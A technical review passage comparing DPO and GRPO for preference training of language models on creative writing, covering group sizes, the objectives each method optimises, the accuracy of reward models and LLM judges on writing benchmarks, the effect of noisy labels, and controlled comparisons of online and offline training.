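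Wu and colleagues argue that the contrast between outputs in a group matters more than the accuracy of the baseline, which is the usual reason given for large groups. Two outputs for the same prompt have much in common, so subtracting one gradient from the other cancels some of their shared noise. To test this, they compared groups of 2 with groups of 16 on mathematics. The groups of 2 retained 98.1 per cent of the average performance of the groups of 16, while using 12.5 per cent as many generated answers and 21 per cent of the training time.

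The better group size varied between runs. In one run, models trained with groups of 16 solved 56.4 per cent of a set of competition problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 46.8 per cent for groups of 2. In another, groups of 2 did better, with 38.9 per cent compared with 34.2 per cent for groups of 16.

Small groups also have a known weakness, which is that they are less likely to contain both right and wrong answers. If the policy solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, 18 per cent of pairs contain both, compared with 81 per cent of groups of 16. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends two samples mainly for problems that the policy solves 30 to 70 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues argue, however, that for the same total number of answers, training with pairs is no less likely to produce a right answer over the whole run.

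On creative tasks, finely graded scores rarely tie, so almost every pair of poems produces a signal. However, two poems with nearly equal scores get the same +1 and −1 as two with very different scores. Wu and colleagues tested only right-or-wrong rewards and left graded ones to future work, so their 98.1 per cent figure may not carry over to poems.

### What still separates GRPO from DPO

DPO's weight on a pair, σ(−m), shrinks as the policy learns to separate the two outputs. GRPO gives the higher-scoring of two poems an advantage of +1 however strongly the policy already favours it. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* treats this as a flaw and proposes ConSPO, a group method with weights that also shrink. ConSPO averaged 44.4 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 40.0 for GRPO. But it also scores outputs by their likelihood and adds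 a margin that grows during training, so the shrinking weights may explain only part of the gain.

GRPO has less need for a fading weight because it does not keep training on the same samples. Offline DPO trains on the same two poems on every pass through the data, and without the weight it would keep pushing their probabilities apart. GRPO discards its samples after one or a few updates, and once training has made a poem unlikely, it will rarely appear in later groups.

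DPO and GRPO also use the reference model differently. In DPO it is part of the margin, so it affects the weight of every pair, but the loss compares the policy with it only on outputs in the dataset. GRPO has a separate penalty for departing from the reference model, computed on the policy's own new outputs, and developers can remove it by setting β to zero. Liu and colleagues do this for mathematics, because a program that checks answers remains accurate however much the policy changes. They note that this is not true of a learned reward model. Creative tasks usually rely on such a model or on an LLM judge, so the case for removing the penalty is weaker.

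Since the two gradients share the same bracketed term, a GRPO update could in principle also cause likelihood displacement, in which the better output loses probability along with the worse one. In offline DPO, nobody scores the outputs that gain the lost probability. In GRPO, those outputs can appear in a later group, where the scorer can give them low scores. This protection comes from drawing fresh samples during training, which online DPO also does.

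GRPO therefore needs a scorer that can rate new outputs at every step, whereas DPO can learn from votes that people cast years ago. One of Albalak and colleagues' baselines adapts a DPO-style method to GRPO by replacing labelled pairs, which they call expensive and limiting to collect, with new samples that a reward model scores. The reward also includes a diversity term.

Reusing old samples is also harder to justify with GRPO than with PPO. PPO uses probability ratios to correct for slightly outdated samples, and Lanchantin and colleagues explain that the proof behind this correction relies on a separate advantage for each token. GRPO has one advantage for the whole output, so they used it only with samples from the current policy. Developers can still apply a group-relative method offline, as Ajayi and Mitra did for jokes.

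### Which preferences GRPO optimises

DPO and GRPO start from the same objective, but GRPO's normalisation changes the policy that training leads to. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out which policies a further GRPO step would leave unchanged. They ignored clipping and treated each output as a whole. For every output that the policy still produces, their result amounts to

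π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) / (1 − a(y)/β)

where a(y) is the average advantage that output y receives when the policy itself writes the rest of the group. The shared objective instead multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales.

In groups of two, the average advantage a(y) is the probability that y beats another of the policy's outputs minus the probability that it loses. A poem that beats 90 per cent of the policy's poems and loses to the rest has an average advantage of 0.8, regardless of the margins by which it wins. GRPO with groups of two therefore optimises a win rate against the policy's own outputs.

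Suppose the reference model writes only two poems for a prompt, poem A with probability 0.1 and poem B with probability 0.9, and the scorer always rates A higher. With β at 0.04, the final probability of A depends on the method and, under the shared objective, on the score gap:

| Score gap | Shared objective | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.999 |
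| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | above 0.999 | 0.96 | 0.999 |

Any consistent lead is enough to decide the outcome under GRPO, whereas under the shared objective a tiny lead changes little and a large one is decisive. Vojnovic and Yun conclude that at this value of β, the default in a popular software package when they wrote, the result may mostly reflect the reward. A judge's slight but consistent preference for rhyme could therefore nearly eliminate unrhymed poems. The effect is weaker when judgments are inconsistent. If A wins only 55 per cent of its comparisons with B, its final probability with groups of two is 0.66.

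They also found that GRPO's penalty works somewhat differently from how its designers described it. Its value estimates KL(policy ‖ reference), but its gradient matches that of KL(reference ‖ policy), which mainly keeps the policy from making the reference model's outputs very unlikely. This is why poem B keeps a probability of about 0.04 with groups of two, even when its score is far lower.

With large groups, dividing scores by their standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation. If the policy narrows to a few similar poems with similar scores, the standard deviation falls, which weakens the penalty that pulls the policy back towards the more varied reference model.

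Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO returns to the shared objective when it omits division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, and uses a corrected penalty whose gradient matches that of the intended KL term.

### Samples and scoring calls

The next table compares the number of outputs and judgments needed to train on 1,000 prompts for ten passes. An output is one generated poem, and a judgment is either a score for one poem or a choice between two.

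| Recipe | Outputs generated | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, one pair per prompt | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Offline DPO, best and worst of eight | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Online DPO, best and worst of eight | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 80,000 | 80,000 |

Most of the difference comes from how often the policy generates new outputs. Online DPO needs as many poems and scores as GRPO with groups of the same size, but its updates take somewhat less computation because it trains on only two of the eight poems, while GRPO trains on all of them.

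Shao and colleagues had about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 outputs for each, so a full pass would require generating and scoring 9.2 million outputs. Smaller groups reduce training time by less than they reduce the number of samples, because generating text is only part of the work. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a smaller group needed 12.5 per cent of the samples but 21 per cent of the training time.

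The type of judge matters too. A reward model can score 80,000 poems quickly, but few developers could pause a training run to collect 80,000 human judgements. An LLM judge that only compares two poems at a time would need 28 comparisons to cover every pair in a group of eight, but only one for a DPO pair.

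## Where the preference signal comes from and how often it is right

DPO and GRPO both depend on someone or something to decide which of two poems is better. If the decision is wrong, both methods train the policy towards the worse poem. Reward models can pick the better answer 95 per cent of the time on a standard benchmark of safety, facts and instruction following, but many do little better than chance on creative writing.

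### Six sources of preference

| Source | What it supplies | Use in DPO | Use in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader votes | Vote counts for published texts | Direct | Only through a trained scorer |
| Trained annotators | Marks or choices for a limited set of texts | Direct | Only through a trained scorer |
| Scalar reward model | A number for any text | Labels pairs | Scores new outputs |
| LLM judge | A choice between two texts, or a mark | Labels pairs | Scores new outputs |
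| Reasoning reward model | A written critique, then a choice or a mark | Labels pairs | Scores new outputs, more slowly |
| Rubric | Written criteria | Guides whoever labels the pairs | Guides the scorer |

The first two sources involve people, who cannot judge outputs as fast as a GRPO run generates them, so a developer must first train a scorer on their preferences. The scorer can be a scalar reward model, which returns only a number, or a reasoning reward model (also called a generative reward model), which writes out its reasons before giving a judgement. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses reasoning reward models to provide the reward for GRPO on general instructions, and *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) presents one for storytelling.

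Datasets often mix these sources. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on about 100,000 pairs of stories. In about 6,000 pairs, the chosen story had more readers on a Chinese website. In another 30,000, a person wrote the chosen story and the rejected one was a language model's deliberately flawed rewrite. 10,000 more compare a continuation by a model that had seen the human author's version with one by a model that had not. In the rest, more than half of the total, a language model chose the preferred story, so DPO on this dataset would rely largely on a model's choices.

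### Trained annotators: WritingPreferenceBench

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li et al., 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which tests whether scorers can recognise the better of two texts when neither contains obvious mistakes. Twenty language models responded to prompts in eight genres, including fiction, poetry, scripts and humour. An automatic filter removed responses with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, then marked the remaining responses from 0 to 3 for creative quality.

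A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better response, the marks differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too different. This produced 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs. The table shows how often each kind of scorer agreed with the annotators. The judges were "zero-shot", meaning they received instructions but no training on the task.

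| Scorer | Models tested | Mean accuracy | Lowest and highest, by model and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% to 62.6% |
| Zero-shot LLM judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0% to 68.7% |
| Reasoning reward models | 3 | about 65% | 50.3% to 81.8% |

Ying and colleagues give 81.8 per cent as the accuracy of reasoning reward models, but only one model reached it, and only in English. The averages also don't show that scalar and reasoning models overlap in accuracy. The best scalar model scored 62.6 per cent in English, level with a reasoning model twice its size. The scalar average is uncertain because two of the four scalar models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

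LLM judges with built-in reasoning did no better than the other LLM judges, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1 per cent in English. Written reasoning alone therefore does not explain the reasoning reward models' better results. Those models were also trained to judge preferences, which may matter more.

Accuracy varied widely by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80 per cent of English poetry pairs but only 34.8 per cent of English script pairs. One scalar model scored 18.2 per cent on Chinese poetry and 61.5 per cent on Chinese role-playing. Some of this spread is probably chance, because the Chinese poetry category appears to contain only 11 pairs. A score of 18.2 per cent matches 2 right answers out of 11, and most of the other scores in that category also fit that total. The humour category is larger, and the 14 judges averaged about 49 per cent on it in English, with a best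 score of 58.5 per cent.

The length matching was also loose. The chosen English responses averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. So a scorer that favoured longer texts might do better than chance.

### Reader votes: LitBench

Votes are plentiful, but they depend on more than quality. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) paired stories written for the same prompt on a Reddit forum where people answer writing prompts. It kept only stories with at least 10 votes and pairs whose vote counts differed by at least 25 per cent. The story with more votes also had to be the newer one, so it could not have won by being online longer.

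The longer story won in about 65 per cent of the resulting pairs. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often, which left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. They then trained small reward models on larger datasets made without some of these filters. Without the rule about posting times, accuracy levelled off at 65 per cent. Without the length balancing, it reached 70 per cent, but the model chose the longer story in most cases.

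With the full filtering, the best scalar reward model agreed with the votes on 78 per cent of test pairs. A generative model that named the winner without giving reasons did almost as well. The best zero-shot judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73 per cent, and the smallest open models scored between 58 and 60 per cent. Training the generative model on examples from GPT-4.1 to write reasons first lowered its accuracy to 72 per cent.

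A policy trained with GRPO writes its own stories, so its scorer must also work on machine-written text. To test this, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their best reward model ranked them. Crowd workers compared the top story with the bottom one and chose the top story 56.4 per cent of the time. An earlier version of the paper (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) gave the split as 57 to 41 per cent, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at chance. Individual readers disagree, so no scorer could match all their choices, but this is still a small advantage for the story ranked first of 64 over the one ranked last.

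The model also did poorly on five outside benchmarks of writing quality, many of whose texts were written or edited with language models. It scored 50, 67, 48, 47 and 54 per cent, which suggests that it had learned what one forum likes in human stories more than what makes writing good in general. In the pairs that the researchers read closely, the stories the forum preferred often had a twist or surprising humour.

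### Newer judges, rubrics and written reasons

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. The creative-writing part of their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, consists of 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, so it offers new evidence about judges but not about readers. Accuracy averaged 57.8 per cent, and the best result was 63.9 per cent, from Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on.

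Giving the judges a rubric raised their average accuracy on one set of research reports from 55 to 71 per cent. On creative writing, the rubric helped only GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose from 52.7 to 57.2 per cent, while the other judges stayed level or did slightly worse. A judge can check whether a research report covers a required topic, but telling a judge to reward fresh images helps little if it cannot recognise them.

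Chen and colleagues also showed each judge every pair in both orders. The judges' choices changed with the order in anywhere from 10.6 per cent of pairs (Kimi-K2.6) to 78.7 per cent (GPT-4o-mini). DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its choice in 62 per cent of pairs and had an overall accuracy of 58.4 per cent. A pair with a changed choice counts as half right, so its accuracy on the remaining pairs must have been about 72 per cent. A developer labelling pairs for DPO could keep only those. But consistent choices are not always accurate. By the same calculation, Kimi-K2.6 was right in only about 57 per cent of the pairs where its choice stayed the same.

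Li and colleagues found that the best of six public reward models scored 69.8 per cent on LitBench, below the 78 per cent scored by the model trained on the forum's votes. They also trained judges with DPO and with GRPO on the same preference data, using two base models. The DPO judges scored higher on LitBench, with 69.3 per cent against 66.7 for one base model and 64.3 against 63.3 for the other. The GRPO judges scored slightly higher on average across seven benchmarks for both base models.

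A judge choosing between two options can be right by chance or for poor reasons, and training that rewards only the verdict will then reinforce the accompanying critique too. When Li and colleagues dropped the reward for critique quality from their method, 25.8 per cent of right verdicts came with critiques that disagreed substantially with a human's, compared with 17.1 per cent when they kept it. These were general tasks, but *What is Good?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between reasoning and assessment for literature. One model's reasoning listed a text's vocabulary as a strength, yet its assessment did not change when the researchers simplified the vocabulary. Developers therefore cannot rely on a critique to show what a scorer rewards.

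### How much signal survives random errors

Suppose a scorer labels a fraction p of pairs correctly and makes its mistakes at random. Let g be the push that a correct label gives the policy, towards the better poem and away from the worse one. A wrong label gives the opposite push, −g. The average push is

p × g + (1 − p) × (−g) = (2p − 1) × g

When preference labels are 50 per cent accurate, the effects of correct and incorrect labels cancel out. At 53 per cent accuracy, 6 per cent of the signal from error-free labels remains, and at 80 per cent accuracy, 60 per cent remains.

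More data can compensate for a weaker signal, because the signal grows in proportion to the number of pairs while the noise grows with the square root of that number. If each label is correct with probability p, a developer needs about 1/(2p − 1)² times as many pairs to match the precision of clean labels.

| Accuracy | Example | Signal left | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
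| 53% | Scalar models, WritingPreferenceBench | 6% | 278 times |
| 58% | Judges, LongJudgeBench creative writing | 16% | 39 times |
| 65% | Reasoning models, WritingPreferenceBench | 30% | 11 times |
| 73% | Best zero-shot judge, LitBench | 46% | 5 times |
| 78% | Best trained model, LitBench | 56% | 3 times |

These figures are rough guides, because accuracy depends on which pairs are compared. Both benchmarks leave out near ties, which a GRPO group may well contain. Labels should be more accurate for DPO pairs that set the best response against the worst.

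The formula describes the first step of DPO and any step of GRPO with groups of two. Wrong labels gain influence later in DPO training because the loss gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks against their label. Suppose the policy has learned to rank every pair correctly, with a scaled margin of 2. Each correctly labelled pair then has a weight of 0.12, and each wrongly labelled pair has a weight of 0.88. If 80 per cent of the labels are right, the wrong labels have more total weight than the right ones (0.18 against 0.10), and the margin shrinks until it reaches 1.39. Random errors limit how strongly DPO separates good poems from bad ones, provided the policy learns a general preference rather than memorising individual pairs. GRPO's weights do not change in this way, so its net update continues in the same direction until the KL penalty balances it.

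### Errors that do not average out

The calculation fails if the mistakes have a pattern. Suppose readers who don't care about ornament compare 100 pairs of poems. In 60 pairs, the two poems are equally ornate. The better poem is the more ornate one in 20 pairs and the plainer one in the other 20. A scorer that picks the better poem when the two are equally ornate, and the more ornate poem when they are not, is right in 80 pairs.

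An accuracy of 80 per cent does not distinguish the first scorer from a second one that is right equally often but makes its mistakes at random. Among the 40 pairs that differ in ornament, the second scorer picks the ornate poem about 20 times, so the policy learns no preference either way. The first scorer picks the ornate poem all 40 times, so the policy learns to write ornate poems. With ten times as many pairs, the second scorer's errors matter less, but the policy learns the first scorer's preference for ornament more reliably.

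Real scorers make systematic errors. Xia and colleagues tested scorers on picking the best of four stories, where guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. One reward model was right only 14.9 per cent of the time over 1,133 sets, too low to be bad luck. The best existing scorer, GPT-4o, reached 66.3 per cent, and a reward model trained on the researchers' own pairs reached 75 per cent. Existing scorers did worse when the preferred story was written by a person and the alternatives by machines, so they tended to favour machine-written stories. Training a policy with such a scorer would do little to make it write more like a human author.

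Adding more judges may not help, because judges can share a bias. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), a paper on reviews of scientific literature, two LLM judges from different developers agreed with each other more than 70 per cent of the time on every criterion, even where they agreed poorly with experts. The paper attributes this to a shared preference for surface polish. By contrast, a developer can easily neutralise sensitivity to the order of two texts by shuffling them, so that the resulting errors favour no particular style and behave like random ones.

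### The same error in DPO and GRPO

In offline DPO, a scorer's bias toward ornate writing enters the data only once, when the scorer labels the pairs. Training then raises the probability of the ornate poems in the dataset relative to the plain ones. The policy may produce poems more ornate than any in the dataset, but the scorer does not reward them because it only labels the original pairs. The developer can also inspect these pairs and rebalance them before training, as Fein and colleagues did for length.

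In GRPO, the scorer rates every new group of outputs. If it gives the most ornate of eight poems the highest score, training makes that poem more likely. The poems in later groups are then more ornate, and the most ornate of them again scores highest. Even a slight bias can start this cycle, because GRPO scales up small score gaps.

GRPO also gives rare scoring errors more chances to affect training. Suppose the scorer greatly overrates a stock phrase that the initial policy uses in 1 output out of 1,000. With 1,000 prompts and eight outputs for each, an offline DPO dataset would draw on about 8 outputs containing the phrase. Ten passes of GRPO over the same prompts, with groups of eight, would generate 80,000 outputs, and about 80 would contain the phrase even if its frequency stayed the same. Each high score also makes the phrase more frequent, which can lead to reward exploitation over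 a long run.

If a model labelled the pairs, DPO does not protect against that model's bias. The fixed set of samples limits the error in offline DPO, but online DPO would repeat the cycle of sampling and scoring, as GRPO does. DPO's main advantage here is that it can learn directly from human choices. Those choices have their own patterns, such as the link between length and votes in LitBench.

### When readers disagree

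A label that differs from the majority's choice, which this section has counted as wrong so far, may only reflect a difference in taste. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers trained in creative writing with 516 other college-educated readers. When the model received only instructions and examples in its prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred human writing, while the general readers rated the AI's writing as better. Pooling everyone's votes would hide the smaller group's preference.

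The trained readers also agreed with one another about writing quality more than the general readers did. They scored 0.41 and the general readers 0.08, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) cites the same figure of 0.41 for experts who applied a set of creativity tests to stories.

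Some disagreement between readers is usable information. Suppose half of an audience prefers puns to deadpan jokes 90 per cent of the time, and the other half prefers deadpan jokes just as often. If their labels are pooled, each style wins half the comparisons, so 2p − 1 is zero. If each half is labelled separately, p is 0.9 and 80 per cent of the signal remains, but the policy then needs information about which half it is writing for.

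Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, adapted GRPO to this situation. Their method, P-GRPO, sorts users into audiences and keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the rewards that each audience's outputs have received. It replaces the averages of the current group of outputs with these long-run figures:

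A_i = (r_i − μ_audience) / σ_audience

For the four poems scored 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59, ordinary GRPO gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the audience's scores have a long-run mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.187, P-GRPO gives advantages of only 0.05, 0, 0 and −0.05, which avoids inflating a trivial difference. If the long-run mean is 0.50 instead, all four poems get positive advantages of about 0.5 to 0.6 because they all score above this audience's average.

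Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary GRPO favours dominant preferences. In their worked example, three audiences accept 90, 50 and 10 per cent of outputs. The average size of the advantage under GRPO is 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6, so the middle audience has the most influence. But P-GRPO, which uses each audience's long-run mean and standard deviation, gives the same three numbers, because the example already uses those statistics for GRPO. GRPO also compares only outputs written for the same user and prompt, so it does not mix audiences within a group. The methods differ when a small group of outputs is untypical. For example, if the audience that accepts 10 per cent of outputs accepts all four in a group, each output gets an advantage of 0 under GRPO and 3 under P-GRPO.

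The long-run mean is a problem for creative work because it combines scores from different prompts, while a Bradley–Terry reward model's scores are comparable only within one prompt. If the model gives higher scores to all poems about the sea, P-GRPO will reinforce even the bad ones.

The experiments avoided this problem by scoring each text on its similarity to an existing one. In one task, the policy wrote music reviews in the style of seven invented people. With Qwen3-8B, P-GRPO scored 0.627 for word overlap with the reference reviews, compared with 0.608 for GRPO and 0.566 for GDPO, an offline version of DPO that also separates audiences. For book reviews, the scores were 0.614, 0.608 and 0.499 respectively. P-GRPO and GRPO, the two online methods, were trained directly on overlap scores, which favours them over GDPO in this test.

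On a separate task, predicting which film a user would watch next, P-GRPO lost its advantage when the researchers assigned users to audiences at random, so the grouping has to reflect real differences between users. On the two datasets where the researchers used an LLM judge, it also preferred P-GRPO's texts to GRPO's for every audience. No human readers compared the texts, and similarity to an existing review is a poor measure of how much a reader would enjoy a new joke or story.

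## Fixed pairs or fresh samples: output quality in controlled comparisons

In the music-review experiments, P-GRPO and GRPO used newly generated reviews throughout training, while GDPO used a fixed set. The methods therefore differed in both their loss and the freshness of their samples, and either could explain a gap in quality. Most comparisons of DPO with GRPO have the same problem.

Some papers treat fixed pairs as part of the definition of DPO, and fresh samples as part of the definition of GRPO. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation, describes DPO as offline and GRPO as its online counterpart. In *Aligning Text, Code, and Vision*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model that draws charts, and left DPO out of their comparison because they had no preference data. But their scorer already rated eight charts for each request, so they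 could have created preference data by pairing the best chart with the worst.

Online DPO makes its pairs from new replies at every step. Its main difference from GRPO is then the loss, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. In semi-online DPO, the replies come from a copy of the policy that the developer refreshes every s steps. With s = 10, that copy is at most nine updates behind the current policy.

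Separating the effect of fresh samples from the effect of the loss takes at least three runs with the same prompts and scorer: offline DPO, online DPO and online GRPO. The gap between the two DPO runs measures the effect of fresh samples, and the gap between online DPO and GRPO measures that of the loss.

### Changing the refresh interval

Lanchantin and colleagues ran this test on general chat. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, and trained it for 1,500 steps. They took the 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and scored the replies with Athene-RM-8B, an open reward model.

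They evaluated the trained models on two benchmarks, each with two LLM judges, GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o. In AlpacaEval, the judge compares each reply with one from a GPT-4 model, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. Arena-Hard uses harder user requests. The paper's results table swaps the headings of its two middle columns, as its error margins and a later table show. The following table corrects this.

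| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO (online) | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

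Switching from offline to online DPO, with the loss unchanged, raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 29.9 points under one judge and 23.4 under the other. Online DPO beat GRPO by only 7.9 and 3.7 points when both used equally fresh samples. GRPO beat offline DPO by 22.0 and 19.7 points, so without the online DPO run, readers could easily have attributed that gap to GRPO's loss.

On Arena-Hard, online DPO scores 5.1 points higher than GRPO with GPT-4-1106 as judge, but GRPO scores 3.9 points higher with GPT-4o. The error margins do not overlap under either judge, so the choice of test prompts probably does not explain the disagreement. However, those margins do not measure how much the scores would vary between training runs. Under both judges, every method that uses fresh or recent samples scores higher than offline DPO.

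With s = 10, semi-online DPO closed more than 90 per cent of the gap between offline and online DPO on three of the four measures, but only 39 per cent on the fourth, Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge. An interval of 100 steps (s = 100) made the chat runs too unstable to use. It worked well on mathematics, where semi-online DPO scored 58.9 per cent on a standard test, compared with 58.7 for online DPO, 58.1 for GRPO and 53.7 for offline DPO. One difference is that the chat runs had far fewer prompts, so 100 steps covered the whole set about three times.

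Fresh samples may help partly because they provide more data. One pass through the 1,000 chat prompts took 32 steps, so 1,500 steps amount to about 47 passes. An online run generates new replies on every pass, so it can train on up to about 47 pairs per prompt, whereas an offline run that reuses its first replies has only one.

Semi-online training is also convenient. The copy that writes the replies stays the same for s steps, so it can write all the replies for those steps in parallel. *CoRe* (2026) describes a commercial video-search system that uses a semi-online method to train a model that rewrites search queries. Its developers can run the scorer at quiet times, and they once replaced it between phases of training. They report that their experience agrees with earlier findings that semi-online training can come close to fully online training.

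None of these experiments tested creative work. Lanchantin and colleagues trained on general chat, both evaluators were language models, and the benchmark scores depend on correctness as well as appeal. After further training on mathematics alone, the online DPO chat model's AlpacaEval win rate, judged by GPT-4o, rose from 62.8 to 71.9, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 50.4 to 62.3. The researchers suggest this happened because both benchmarks include mathematics and programming questions. Mathematics training would be unlikely to improve a model's jokes as much.

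### What happened during training

The chat models wrote longer replies as online and semi-online training went on, because the reward model tended to give longer replies higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues left the reward unchanged, but saved the model at intervals and chose the version with the highest length-adjusted score on about 470 held-out prompts. The table above therefore compares the best saved version from each run and does not show what happened later.

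On mathematics, replies could instead become very short when online DPO used a frozen reference model, and the reward fell too. Updating the reference model along with the policy reduced this risk. Dividing by reply length made GRPO less stable.

They also measured entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more possible next words. On mathematics, entropy fell sharply under online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO. It appeared steady under offline DPO, but the researchers measured it on text from the original model, so they would have missed any fall in the trained one. Chat training reduced entropy less, possibly because reward-model scores vary gradually while mathematics answers are either right or wrong. Adding a loss term that rewarded high entropy did not reliably keep it stable.

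DPO runs often diverged suddenly. Raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser, made training more stable. Adam turns gradients into parameter updates, dividing each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus epsilon. If epsilon is too small, even a tiny gradient that is mostly noise produces a full-sized update. Raising epsilon also slowed training, but a higher learning rate could offset the slowdown.

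Likelihood displacement was not a serious problem in the mathematics runs. The chosen replies lost little probability under online or semi-online DPO, and adding a likelihood term to the loss did not help. This fits the idea that fresh samples protect against displacement, though the researchers did not test that directly.

Several experiments on mathematics changed the loss while keeping the samples recent. One version of DPO used every pair of a right and a wrong answer in a group instead of a single random pair. Another added the GRPO loss to that version. Neither changed the reward substantially. These results and the similar scores of online DPO and GRPO suggest that the exact form of the loss matters little for mathematics once the samples are recent.

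### GRPO with older samples

Lanchantin and colleagues varied the age of the samples only for DPO, but many GRPO runs reuse their samples. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) calls GRPO near on-policy because developers commonly make about four updates on each batch before collecting another.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) went further and made 32 updates on each batch while training a small model on school mathematics. With fresh samples at every update, the model solved 52.6 per cent of the test problems. With older samples and GRPO's usual clipping, two runs reached 53.8 and 52.1 per cent, so using older samples did not measurably reduce accuracy. Without any correction for the samples' age, accuracy fell to 48.1 and 49.1 per cent. Correcting for age with probability ratios but no clipping gave 48.0 and 46.3 per cent, because a few tokens with very large ratios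 distorted the updates.

So a developer can also run GRPO semi-online, at least on mathematics. However, each of the 32 updates used only eight samples, and larger updates might move the policy further from the model that generated the samples.

### Creative writing

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, compared DPO, GRPO and PPO with the same prompts and reward model. They trained on about 7,500 general chat requests and made two versions of each model, one that writes a plan before replying and one that replies directly. Their tests included a creative-writing benchmark in which each model writes 96 story chapters and GPT-4.1 marks them from 0 to 100.

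Their DPO was offline in the sense used here, because all the pairs were written before DPO began. They call it "on-policy" because the model being trained wrote the pairs itself. PPO and GRPO both used fresh samples. The table gives the creative-writing scores of models that had SFT first.

| Starting model | Plans first | SFT only | Offline DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 75.2 | 78.3 | 71.3 | 84.2 |
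| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 75.1 | 76.6 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 61.9 | 70.5 | 69.7 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 69.5 | 74.8 | 77.2 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 78.5 | 80.2 | 83.2 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes | 78.7 | 81.6 | 85.3 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 65.4 | 71.3 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | 71.0 | 73.7 | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| Average | | 71.9 | 75.9 | 77.0 | 76.0 |

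GRPO beat DPO in six of the eight comparisons, by 1.3 to 5.9 points. In the other two, both with Qwen2.5-7B, DPO won by more than 9 points, and GRPO scored below the SFT model it started from. The two methods therefore have almost the same average score.

The same models gave a very different result on chat, where GRPO beat DPO in all eight comparisons, by 9 to 14 points on the average of three benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO greatly improved chat scores, while creative-writing scores fell. A large advantage on general chat, like the one Lanchantin and colleagues found for fresh samples, may therefore be much smaller or absent in stories.

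The comparison is closest to fair for the two Instruct models, where DPO and GRPO had the same learning rate, eight replies per prompt and about 120 updates. GRPO scored higher in all four of these comparisons, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. For the other two models, GRPO's learning rate was about three times DPO's. The experiments did not include online DPO, so even GRPO's small lead on the Instruct models could come from its fresh samples.

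PPO offers some indirect evidence because, like GRPO, it trains on fresh samples, though it calculates advantages differently. Among the models that planned first, PPO beat offline DPO in all four comparisons and scored slightly higher than GRPO in three. Among those that replied directly, it beat DPO only once, so fresh samples alone did not guarantee better stories.

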